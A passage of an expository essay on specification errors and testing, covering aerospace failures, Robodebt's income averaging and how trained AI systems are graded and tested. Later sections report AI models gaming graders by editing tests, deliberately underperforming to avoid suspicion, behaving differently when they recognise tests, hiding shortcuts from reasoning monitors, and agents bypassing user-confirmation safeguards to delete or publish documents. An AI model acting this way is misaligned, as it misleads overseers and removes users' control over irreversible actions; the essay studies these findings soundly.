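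A program can meet its specification without doing the intended task, even when the specification uses "if and only if". *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for sorting a list and removing its duplicates. The specification required a number to be in the result if and only if it was in the input and appeared exactly once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides of this condition are false for every number, so the condition holds. The AI system returned the empty list every time, and the proof checker accepted it.

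### Whether AI can find specification errors

AI systems are best at working out what a person wants when that person answers their questions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which writes several candidate programs from one request, looks for an input on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and the tasks were short, but the method is sensible because it directs the user's attention to the points where the request was ambiguous.

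AI can also look for code that breaks a program's unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to do this, and the simplest methods worked best. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that an engineer at Anthropic had Claude restate some of the company's code formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose own company sells verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it settles whether the code is correct.

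Models do much worse when they have to write the specification themselves. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real requests for changes to open-source software. About a quarter of the changes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. When the model was given a correct formal specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it wrote its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the specifications that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The 95.1% is hard to reproduce outside an experiment, because the agents that prepared the correct specifications could see the right solution.

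*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification that, like Smith's refrigerator contract, is both too loose and too strict. The program swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character unchanged. An AI-written specification for it passed the verifier but allowed any capital letter as the output for a lowercase one, so "a" could become "Q". The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

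Language models write worse specifications when they are shown faulty code. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models given a written requirement and an incorrect program produced a usable specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. When a specification wrongly accepted the faulty program, it was usually because the program had misled the model. De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979 about this lack of independence between specification and program.

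Anyone modelling a larger system must decide what to leave out. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of complex software can reproduce known bugs, but often omit important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches. It also reports that agents could not reliably choose the right level of detail without expert guidance.

Present-day AI has a broad knowledge of what people usually leave unsaid, which the programs of 1985 lacked. A language model might well mention the moon if someone asked what else could send a radar signal back to Greenland. But it may also ignore a requirement that nobody states. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed the tests.

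## How specification errors get past tests

If a specification omits a case, a tester who works from it has no expected result to compare with the output. Code coverage doesn't help either, because programmers seldom write code for a case that nobody has mentioned. So a program can pass every test, with full coverage, and still be unable to handle something that happens in its first week of use.

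In 2007, American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Their computers crashed, and the pilots lost navigation and communication. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, asks whether the requirements should have mentioned the date line. Prokop thinks requirements are far less detailed than that in practice, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error.

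Having a separate team write the tests does not solve the problem if that team works from the same specification. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) points out that AI systems can now produce code, tests and documentation from one specification, so one misreading of an ambiguous requirement can end up in all three. The tests will then pass because they contain the same mistake as the program.

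### Omissions, assumptions, interfaces and rules

The date line was an *omitted case*, a situation that the software had to deal with and that nobody had provided for.

Other specifications contain a *false assumption about the surroundings*. A specification for Thule that left out the moon would be one example. Another comes from the European rocket Ariane 5, which used navigation software written for Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, the software tried to convert a number that was too large for the new format. The navigation system failed and the rocket was lost. Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software* quotes Ladkin's analysis, which found that the requirements for Ariane 5 never included the program's limit on this number, which the flight exceeded. Tests with values from Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed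 the error.

A *misunderstood interface* is a mismatch between two parts that each seem to work. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one ground program output the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, an error of a factor of about 4.45. Each program could pass its own tests if its testers and programmers assumed the same units. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the project had an interface specification and a well-defined testing process. The specification called for metric units, so this was strictly a failure to follow it, which happened because one team did not use the document properly.

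Finally, a specification can contain a *wrong rule*, one that is complete and unambiguous but gives people the wrong answer. Australia's Robodebt scheme had such a rule.

### What testers and investigators have found

In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a study of 387 errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 were related to safety, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. The blogger acolyer, in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, summarises how Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in working methods that made the mistake likely.

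About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but behaved wrongly. These faults, along with missing operations and wrong limits, arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design stage.

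Testing did catch these errors before they could harm a spacecraft. Integration tests run software with hardware and other teams' programs, so they can reveal a false assumption that tests of a single program would miss. Lutz worried that so many dangerous errors had lasted until integration testing.

Prokop studied software errors that got past tests. Over two years, two NASA teams collected every well-documented incident they could find in which software behaved unexpectedly and might, with hindsight, have been written differently. They found 55 incidents that occurred between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace.

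| Prokop's classification | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 | 85% |
| No output | 8 | 15% |
| Adding code could have prevented it | 22 | 40% |
| Traditional programming error | 10 | 18% |
| Could not reasonably have been foreseen | 9 | 16% |

The categories overlap. The paper's abstract gives 16% for programming errors, although its table lists ten incidents. All nine unforeseeable incidents are among the 22 with missing code, which leaves 13 in which, by Prokop's judgement, someone could reasonably have anticipated the missing case. The large share of wrong outputs also matters. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped, but a wrong answer is harder to catch because it may look much like a right one.

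This record cannot show how common each kind of error is in software generally. Testing removes many programming errors before flight, which would lower their share of the incidents even if programmers made them very often. The record also excludes flights on which nothing went wrong.

Several of the classifications are also judgements made with hindsight, as Prokop acknowledges. She counts the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software reacted to faulty sensor data in two crashes that killed 346 people, among the incidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is hard to accept, since a failed sensor is one of the first things a safety analyst should ask about. She also treats Ariane 5 as a programming error with no missing code, while Ladkin called it a requirements error. Both views are defensible, because a programmer could have protected the conversion and a better requirement would have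 specified that protection.

### Leveson's claim about requirements

Leveson (2020) claims in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The blogger egdaylight quotes this sentence and connects it with Smith's argument about the limits of proofs. Tony Hoare, who had once expected proofs to make large programs reliable, said in 1996 that such programs had nearly always failed because of poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

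Prokop's figures support a weaker claim than Leveson's. The 40% of incidents with missing code is a cautious estimate of the share that came from bad requirements. Counting every incident except the ten programming errors would raise the share to 82%, but that would include six incidents that began with a wrong command and seven that began with wrong data. Three of the seven fatal incidents count as programming errors in her table: overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the Patriot's timing error, and a fault in an infusion pump. The figures support Leveson's claim better if one counts deaths instead of incidents, because those three account for 33 of about 400 deaths and the 737 MAX accounts for most of the rest.

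Earlier estimates of the share of problems that come from requirements range from 8% to 40%. Johnson and Holloway report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced 40% of incidents in process-control systems to requirements and 11% to software bugs. Vinter attributed 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports from embedded-systems projects to requirements. Beizer attributed only 8% of more than 16,000 reports from projects funded by the American government to them. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the government's contractors were so much better at requirements. They think Vinter's and Beizer's figures differ because Vinter sorted the reports into nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen.

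Lutz later worked with Inés Mikulski on *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, which examined the 189 most serious post-launch anomalies on seven spacecraft. Forty-four of the anomalies led to changes in the flight software. Fifteen of those changes affected only the code, nine changed the design, and eleven added a requirement. None of the eleven new requirements corrected an old one. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily kept a spacecraft from working out its position, and four made up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits, such as a damaged solar panel.

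So even among critical anomalies, more of the software changes were code fixes than new requirements. Often the engineers did not change the software at all. Lutz and Mikulski's *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* reports that the most common remedy in a slightly larger set of 199 anomalies was to change a procedure or a document, which happened 61 times.

In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski used a broader category that also included cases where the software was right but people had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. The table lists their results beside the other counts.

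| Study | What it counted | Share linked to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Process-control incidents | 40% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly aerospace | 40% (missing code) |
| Vinter | Over 1,000 bug reports | 24% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 326 anomalies in tests of Mars rovers | 20% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 critical anomalies in flight | 13% |
| Beizer | Over 16,000 bug reports | 8% |

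Most of these are counts of bugs and anomalies, while Leveson was writing about accidents, so they do not refute her claim, but they give little support to "virtually all". Johnson and Holloway also warn that the claim is too easy to confirm. After any accident, an investigator can reason that the engineers would have prevented it if they had known about the problem, and conclude that a requirement must have been missing.

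One example is an airliner whose right engine shut down a few minutes after take-off. Both channels of the engine's controller had failed, one because of corrupted memory and the other probably because of cracked solder joints. Someone could call the memory problem a missing requirement, a poor design choice or a gap in testing. Both channels also used the same type of resistor, so both were vulnerable to the same temperature changes. An investigator who looked only for bad requirements might have overlooked this shared weakness.

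Leveson's own earlier paper, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, points to a wider set of causes. It found that several accidents with different technical details shared underlying problems, including complacency about software, unclear responsibility and poor communication. On this evidence, requirements errors account for a large share of serious failures in well-tested systems, and in some records a larger share than coding mistakes. They account for "virtually all" only if a requirements error is defined so broadly that almost any accident would count as one.

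### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency responsible for it. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the system compared these reports with tax records of their yearly earnings, spread evenly over the year. If a difference remained unexplained, the agency used these averaged earnings to calculate a debt.

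A hypothetical claimant earns A$26,000 in a tax year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She has no work for the other 13, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. These figures are invented too.

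| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$5,850 for a woman who owes nothing.

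Most ordinary tests would miss this error. Averaging is exact for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, so tests that use steady wages would produce only correct results. The averaged figures also add up to the right total for the year, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Tests could easily reach full coverage without exposing it, since the core of the calculation is a division and a comparison. Even a test with this claimant's earnings would pass if the tester took the expected result from the specification, because the specification required averaging.

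To expose the error, a test would need uneven earnings and an expected debt of zero, calculated from what the claimant earned in each fortnight. A programmer working only from the specification would have had no reason to write that test. A benefits officer, a welfare lawyer or a student with a summer job could have written it in a few minutes.

Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, recognised the error from the policy alone. His article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, explains that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year. Many people on benefits do not work regular full-time hours, and for students the academic year does not match the tax year. *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, in ANU Reporter, says he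 had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

The Australian system spread earnings evenly when it should have counted each period's earnings separately. The error in Universal Credit was almost the opposite. It counted Danielle Johnson's pay as it arrived, when spreading it more evenly would have been fairer. No general rule about how to treat income would have prevented both errors, so someone had to know what each benefit was for and how its claimants earned their money.

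A failed test probably would not have stopped Robodebt. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not give up debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, according to APRA's overview, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report.

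### Ways to find the errors earlier

*Hazard analysis* starts from possible harm instead of the specification. Analysts choose a dangerous state and work backwards to the conditions that could produce it. In their account of the Space Shuttle's safety work, the National Academies contrast this with failure-mode analysis, which starts from the ways each component can break and works out the effects. Failure-mode analysis is less likely to reveal an accident in which every component does what its specification requires, as the software did at Warsaw.

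Leveson and her colleagues designed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to help prevent such accidents. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Then they look for reasons the controller might make these errors, such as false information about the situation.

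In Robodebt, issuing a debt notice would have been one control action, and an obvious danger would have been issuing it to someone who owed nothing. Analysts would then have had to ask how the system could wrongly identify such a person as a debtor. The tax data gave only a yearly total, so they could have found the averaging problem within a few questions if one of them had known how irregular claimants' work was.

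The method depends on people thinking of the right scenario, as does writing a specification. In a lecture for Gresham College, Martyn Thomas said that most failure-mode analyses still rely on intuition and judgement. RVS, a German research group, notes in a white paper that hazard analysts and requirements writers both struggle to show that they have thought of every case. Lutz and Mikulski could not see how better work on requirements would easily have prevented the eleven additions they studied, because the circumstances were so rare or subtle. They still considered thorough hazard analysis worthwhile for critical systems, since seven of the eleven involved rare events.

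*Off-nominal testing* uses abnormal conditions, such as faulty sensors, missing data or commands in the wrong order. Prokop recommends it, along with random inputs and tests on real hardware under actual flight conditions. Off-nominal testing is most efficient at finding crashes, because testers can recognise a crash without knowing the right answer. But 47 of her 55 incidents involved wrong output, and to catch those, testers need a source of correct answers other than the specification. They also need to know which inputs are normal. Irregular earnings might look unusual to a programmer on a salary, but they were routine for many people on benefits.

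Trials in real conditions supply cases that testers don't have to think of themselves. They are poor at finding very rare events, but they work well for common errors if someone checks the results against outside evidence. Robodebt had a pilot. Suppose officials had chosen 30 averaged debts at random and recalculated them from payslips. If one averaged debt in ten was wrong, they would have had a 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one wrong debt. The check would have taken one official a few days, though the payslips might have been hard to obtain because the scheme went back to debts from 2010–11.

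Users and other experts can also review examples of what the system will do. A benefits officer can judge "earns A$2,000 a fortnight until December, then nothing: no debt" more easily than they can find the flaw in a formula. Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find errors of this kind without being given the rule. One short program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the four AI reviewers missed the swap in all five of their attempts, and one of them, Claude, gave the swapped figures as the correct rule each time. All four missed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes every time. Written examples with the right answers caught every planted error, as expected, since their author already knew where the errors were. The experiments were tiny, but they support having someone who knows the rules from outside the code write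 the examples.

Reviewers will still miss things, so it helps to keep collecting reports once the system is in use. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, operators file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, whether or not it turns out to be a fault. One report that Lutz and Mikulski describe concerned an instrument cover for which "deploy" meant close and "stow" meant open. The project decided not to change that spacecraft, but the report included a warning that the same confusion could arise on later ones.

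## What changes when the system is trained and not programmed

Robodebt's error was in its averaging step, which programmers had written as a rule that anyone could read and critics could point to. A learned system deciding the same cases might contain no such step. Its developers choose the data, the training method and the score that training should raise, and training stores the resulting behaviour in a huge number of numerical weights. It is much less obvious what testers should check such a system against.

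### What serves as the specification

The *training objective* is the score that training is meant to raise. In reinforcement learning, a method used for many current AI agents, the system attempts tasks and a *grader* scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another AI model, whose verdicts can differ from an expert's. Some developers also publish *rules of conduct* for their models in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The organisation that uses the model adds instructions for the job, and testers try the model on a sample of cases.

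Suppose a benefits office wants a model to decide whether claimants had a good reason for missing an appointment. The office intends to excuse anyone who could not reasonably have come.

| | Content | How it can differ from intent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Match officers' past decisions | Officers wrongly refused some people |
| Rules of conduct | Be fair and honest | They do not settle what counts as a good reason |
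| Instructions for the job | Accept illness if there is a doctor's note | The claimant's child was ill |
| Tests | Agree with experts on 5,000 old cases | The office has since moved to a town with no bus service |

The rules of conduct can also conflict with the training objective. The rules may require the model to give claimants its real reasons, but if the objective scores only the decision, training does nothing to make the explanations true. Tests that compare only decisions will not reveal the problem.

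A trained system can learn the wrong behaviour even when its objective matches what its designers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, which worked in training because the coin was always at that end.

Tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), the developers of a small Turkish language model admit that when it failed a test, they added the test's exact questions to the training data, after which the test measured only memorisation. They then trained the model on varied requests of the same kind and kept the test's wording out of the data.

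A learned system is tightly specified only in a narrow sense. Its objective defines exactly how to calculate the score, but very different behaviours can earn the same score.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a model on *held-out data*, which they take from the same source as the training data but set aside for testing. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

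One example was a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start the final stage of training. All ten did about equally well on the standard test, which used pictures from the same types of camera as the training data. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera that was not in the training data. That test had only 287 pictures, but a difference in spread this large was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable estimates of risk for every familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to decide which of the ten models to buy.

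In the retina example, the data did not favour one solution over another, and which one the clinic would get depended on the random numbers. Bad data is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues also mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict the diagnosis in those pictures, so retraining on them would probably produce a model that relied on it too.

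Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times. All the versions identified about 76% of ordinary test pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, yet on average two versions gave different answers on 16% of the pictures. If the pictures were loan applications, many applicants' results would depend on which version the bank had installed. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone refused a loan by one model may have grounds to question the decision's fairness if an equally accurate model would have approved it. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), such sets of equally accurate models are common where outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending.

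Newer language models show similar variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training a model with 35 billion weights three times, changing only the random starting point. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also changed, so an ordinary test would have given some warning. All three versions reliably reasoned in Greek, as intended. Repeating the training overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Three versions of the Turkish model, trained on identical data, failed 3, 9 and 18 questions on one 50-question check.

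A test record therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If the developers retrain the model, even on the same data, testers should treat it as a new system, as Littlewood recommends for repaired safety-critical software. They should also test the model directly under the conditions that matter, such as with a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that developers can get the desired behaviour in such conditions without lowering the model's score on ordinary tests.

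### Working for the grader

Training can reinforce only what the grader detects. If the grader checks whether a program passes its tests, an agent that edits the test files can score as well as one that fixes the program. Developers call this shortcut *reward hacking*. *Reward-seeking* is a model's more general tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows their intent, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

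Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to separate them. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained these further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other version swapped the two goals. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders demanded, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

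Each model then received a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

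The late copy mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, whichever side the leaders were on. A tester who had seen only the version that believed in an honest grader would have recorded that it kept 91% of its promises. With the opposite belief, the same model kept only 13%. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, had a similar result.

One possible explanation is that documents of any kind influence later copies more. Højmark and colleagues tested this by repeating the method on 14 coding tasks with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, company leaders and an invented EU law.

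They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the copies were not the finished model OpenAI released. The extra documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues did not measure the influence of the published Model Spec, so their results cannot show whether a grader influences a model more than written rules of conduct do. The results do show that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on what it believes about the grading.

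More training may not remove the problem. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on this strategy more, because it earns high scores on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from three other organisations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

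### When the system recognises the test

Reliability figures depend on test cases being a fair sample of real use. Evaluation awareness can break this condition even if testers choose the cases perfectly, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A trained model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Conventional software can do it too if someone programs it to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and use their full emissions controls only during those tests.

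Højmark and colleagues came across the problem in tests that stated the grader's preference openly. In one transcript, the model GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. In another, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, so it gave the answer the testers hoped for but from the motive they were trying to detect. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such reasoning is. The risk of it was one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the preference in the task.

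If a model can recognise tests, its results may support a much weaker reliability claim than they appear to. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. After 30,000 cases without a failure, the rule of three would normally support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. But only 3,000 of those cases show how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test, so they support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of tests, the claim weakens to one in 100. Testers seldom know the percentage, and the unrecognised cases may not be typical of real use.

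Laboratories now look for this awareness in models' written reasoning, in their internal activity, and in actions such as searching for the grading script. Højmark and colleagues collect several results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, though neither the task nor its own reasoning had mentioned one. Another system card describes a model that gained access to the answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities.

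These findings are hard to combine into one estimate of how often models recognise tests, because awareness of a grader during training differs from recognising a safety test, and a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, thinks today's models mostly seek a grader's approval and are not secretly pursuing long-term goals, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. But he adds that a model with such a goal could behave exactly the same way.

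### Training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers another way to look for shortcuts. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a weaker model could read a stronger one's reasoning and catch it cheating, and that this could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Including the monitor's verdict in the training reward also improved behaviour, as long as training did not optimise too strongly for it.

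Google later measured what can happen when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In the training run Google analysed, the grader could see the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.

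A monitor that looked only for talk of shortcuts would have made it look as if the model was taking fewer of them. It could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and at most 64% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as those features suggest, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, and it produced no released model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

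The same risk arises whenever a test rewards the appearance of compliance. Suppose the benefits office scores its model higher for writing that it has checked a claimant's payslips. Training will reinforce that statement whether or not the model opened the file. The office would do better to score the model on the system's record of which files were opened, and to keep some tests out of training so that they remain useful as evidence.

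### What learned systems do better

Many of the failures in conventional software happened because nobody had provided for a particular case. A learned system does not need a separate rule for each case. A language model could read a letter from Danielle Johnson about her two pay days and identify why the usual calculation gave an odd result, even if its developers had never heard of assessment periods. It can also prompt the user to clarify an unclear instruction, as TiCoder did when it showed developers an input on which its candidate programs disagreed. The Universal Credit calculator could not prompt anyone to clarify whether "received in that period" was meant to cover a salary paid early.

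Learned systems are also much easier to test than people. An official who decides 20 cases a day would need more than six years to get through 30,000. Many copies of a model can work through them at once, though testers still need a way to tell which answers are correct. Testers can also clear each copy's memory before every case and present the same case twice with one detail changed. An official might well remember the first version. D'Amour and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured whether a language model treated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

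Some experiments on models cannot be done on people. For example, nobody could make two copies of an official and give them opposite beliefs about how their manager assesses their work. Officials may also behave better when an inspector is present. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to distrust some test results, but it is not enough to show that a person would be the safer choice.

### Old errors in written instructions

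An agent that can cope with unforeseen problems can also get around a safeguard. People often extend agents with *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 402 skills from a public marketplace using requests an honest user might make. In 120 of them (29.9%), it found at least one way for the agent to break the skill's own safety rules.

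One skill for smart homes required the agent to confirm with the user before unlocking a door, but when a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it did so without confirming. The skill's script tried to get confirmation through a keyboard prompt, which fails silently when an agent runs the script. The skill also offered a more general command that skipped the check.

Another skill, for managing documents in an application called Coda, required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before any deletion. The agent treated its session as non-interactive, used an option meant for automatic scripts and deleted the document without confirmation. Both skills were written on the assumption that a person would be at the keyboard. Ariane 5's designers made the same kind of mistake when they reused Ariane 4's software.

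The Coda instructions told the agent to publish documents with a command that included a confirmation setting, but the command did not exist. When it failed, the agent sent a request directly to Coda's web service and published the document without confirmation. A conventional script would probably have stopped with an error message.

Rules can also fail to cover a combination of steps. Someone may first give an outside collaborator permission to edit a document, and later publish that document. The rules may allow each action, but together the two actions let the collaborator change what the public sees.

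Li and colleagues found these problems by *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating many varied inputs. Their system turns each written rule into a forbidden sequence of actions, such as a user's request leading to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A language model keeps rewording ordinary requests to bring the agent closer to that sequence, and a fixed procedure checks the record of the agent's actions. Searching one skill took about 11 minutes on average. An AI judge that only read the Coda rules had rated them clear and well written.

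The 29.9% is the share of skills in which a determined search found a violation, so it does not show how often ordinary requests go wrong. The result also depends on translating each rule correctly into a forbidden sequence. But the method checks the agent's actions instead of its account of them, which avoids the weakness that appeared in Google's training run. It also suggests a practical repair, which is for Coda's web service itself to reject any request to publish without the user's confirmation. That would have blocked the agent's improvised request too.

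## What judgement is, and whether it can be specified

The Coda instructions did not cover what to do if the publishing command failed, and when it did fail, the agent chose badly. Written instructions never cover every case, and people rely on judgement for the rest. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued that nobody can specify judgement completely. If they are right, the third premise of the case for delegation depends on whether people can check the results of judgement.

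### Four hard cases

People need judgement when the available rules do not settle the answer. In a *calculation* the rules do settle it, as when a computer adds up a month's pay. *Expertise* is the knowledge and skill someone brings to a decision, and experts do plenty of work that needs little judgement, such as filling in a routine tax return. A *preference* is only a matter of what someone likes, so ordering tea instead of coffee is not a mistake. A judgement can be bad, as when a judge jails someone for dropping a sandwich wrapper.

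A chess move is hard to classify as a matter of judgement because the rules of chess determine the best move in principle, but nobody can search every line of play to find it. Arthur Samuel, in a passage that Moor quotes, estimated that such a search would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three billion moves a second even for checkers, a simpler game. The rules a player can use do not settle the move, so the player needs judgement. In endings with only a few pieces, players can look up the best move in computed tables and no longer need judgement. What counts as judgement therefore depends partly on the methods people have.

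A diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, and laboratory tests or later events may show which. Doctors still need judgement because they often have to act on incomplete evidence, such as when they start treating an infection before anyone has identified the bacteria.

Nothing that happens later can show that three years was the right sentence for a burglary. The law may set a maximum and list what the court should consider, but the judge still has to weigh the harm done against, for example, the offender's youth. The sentence is more than the judge's preference, because other people can find fault with it, for example by pointing out that the judge ignored some evidence or gave a similar offender half as long.

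A professor calculates when she marks a multiple-choice test and uses judgement when she marks an essay. If she adds marks to the essay because the student shares her politics, she is following a preference instead of using judgement.

### The regress of rules

Immanuel Kant defined the power of judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes him. This covers easy cases as well as hard ones. He argued that no set of rules could replace this capacity. The argument has four steps:

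1. To use a rule, someone must recognise that a case falls under it.
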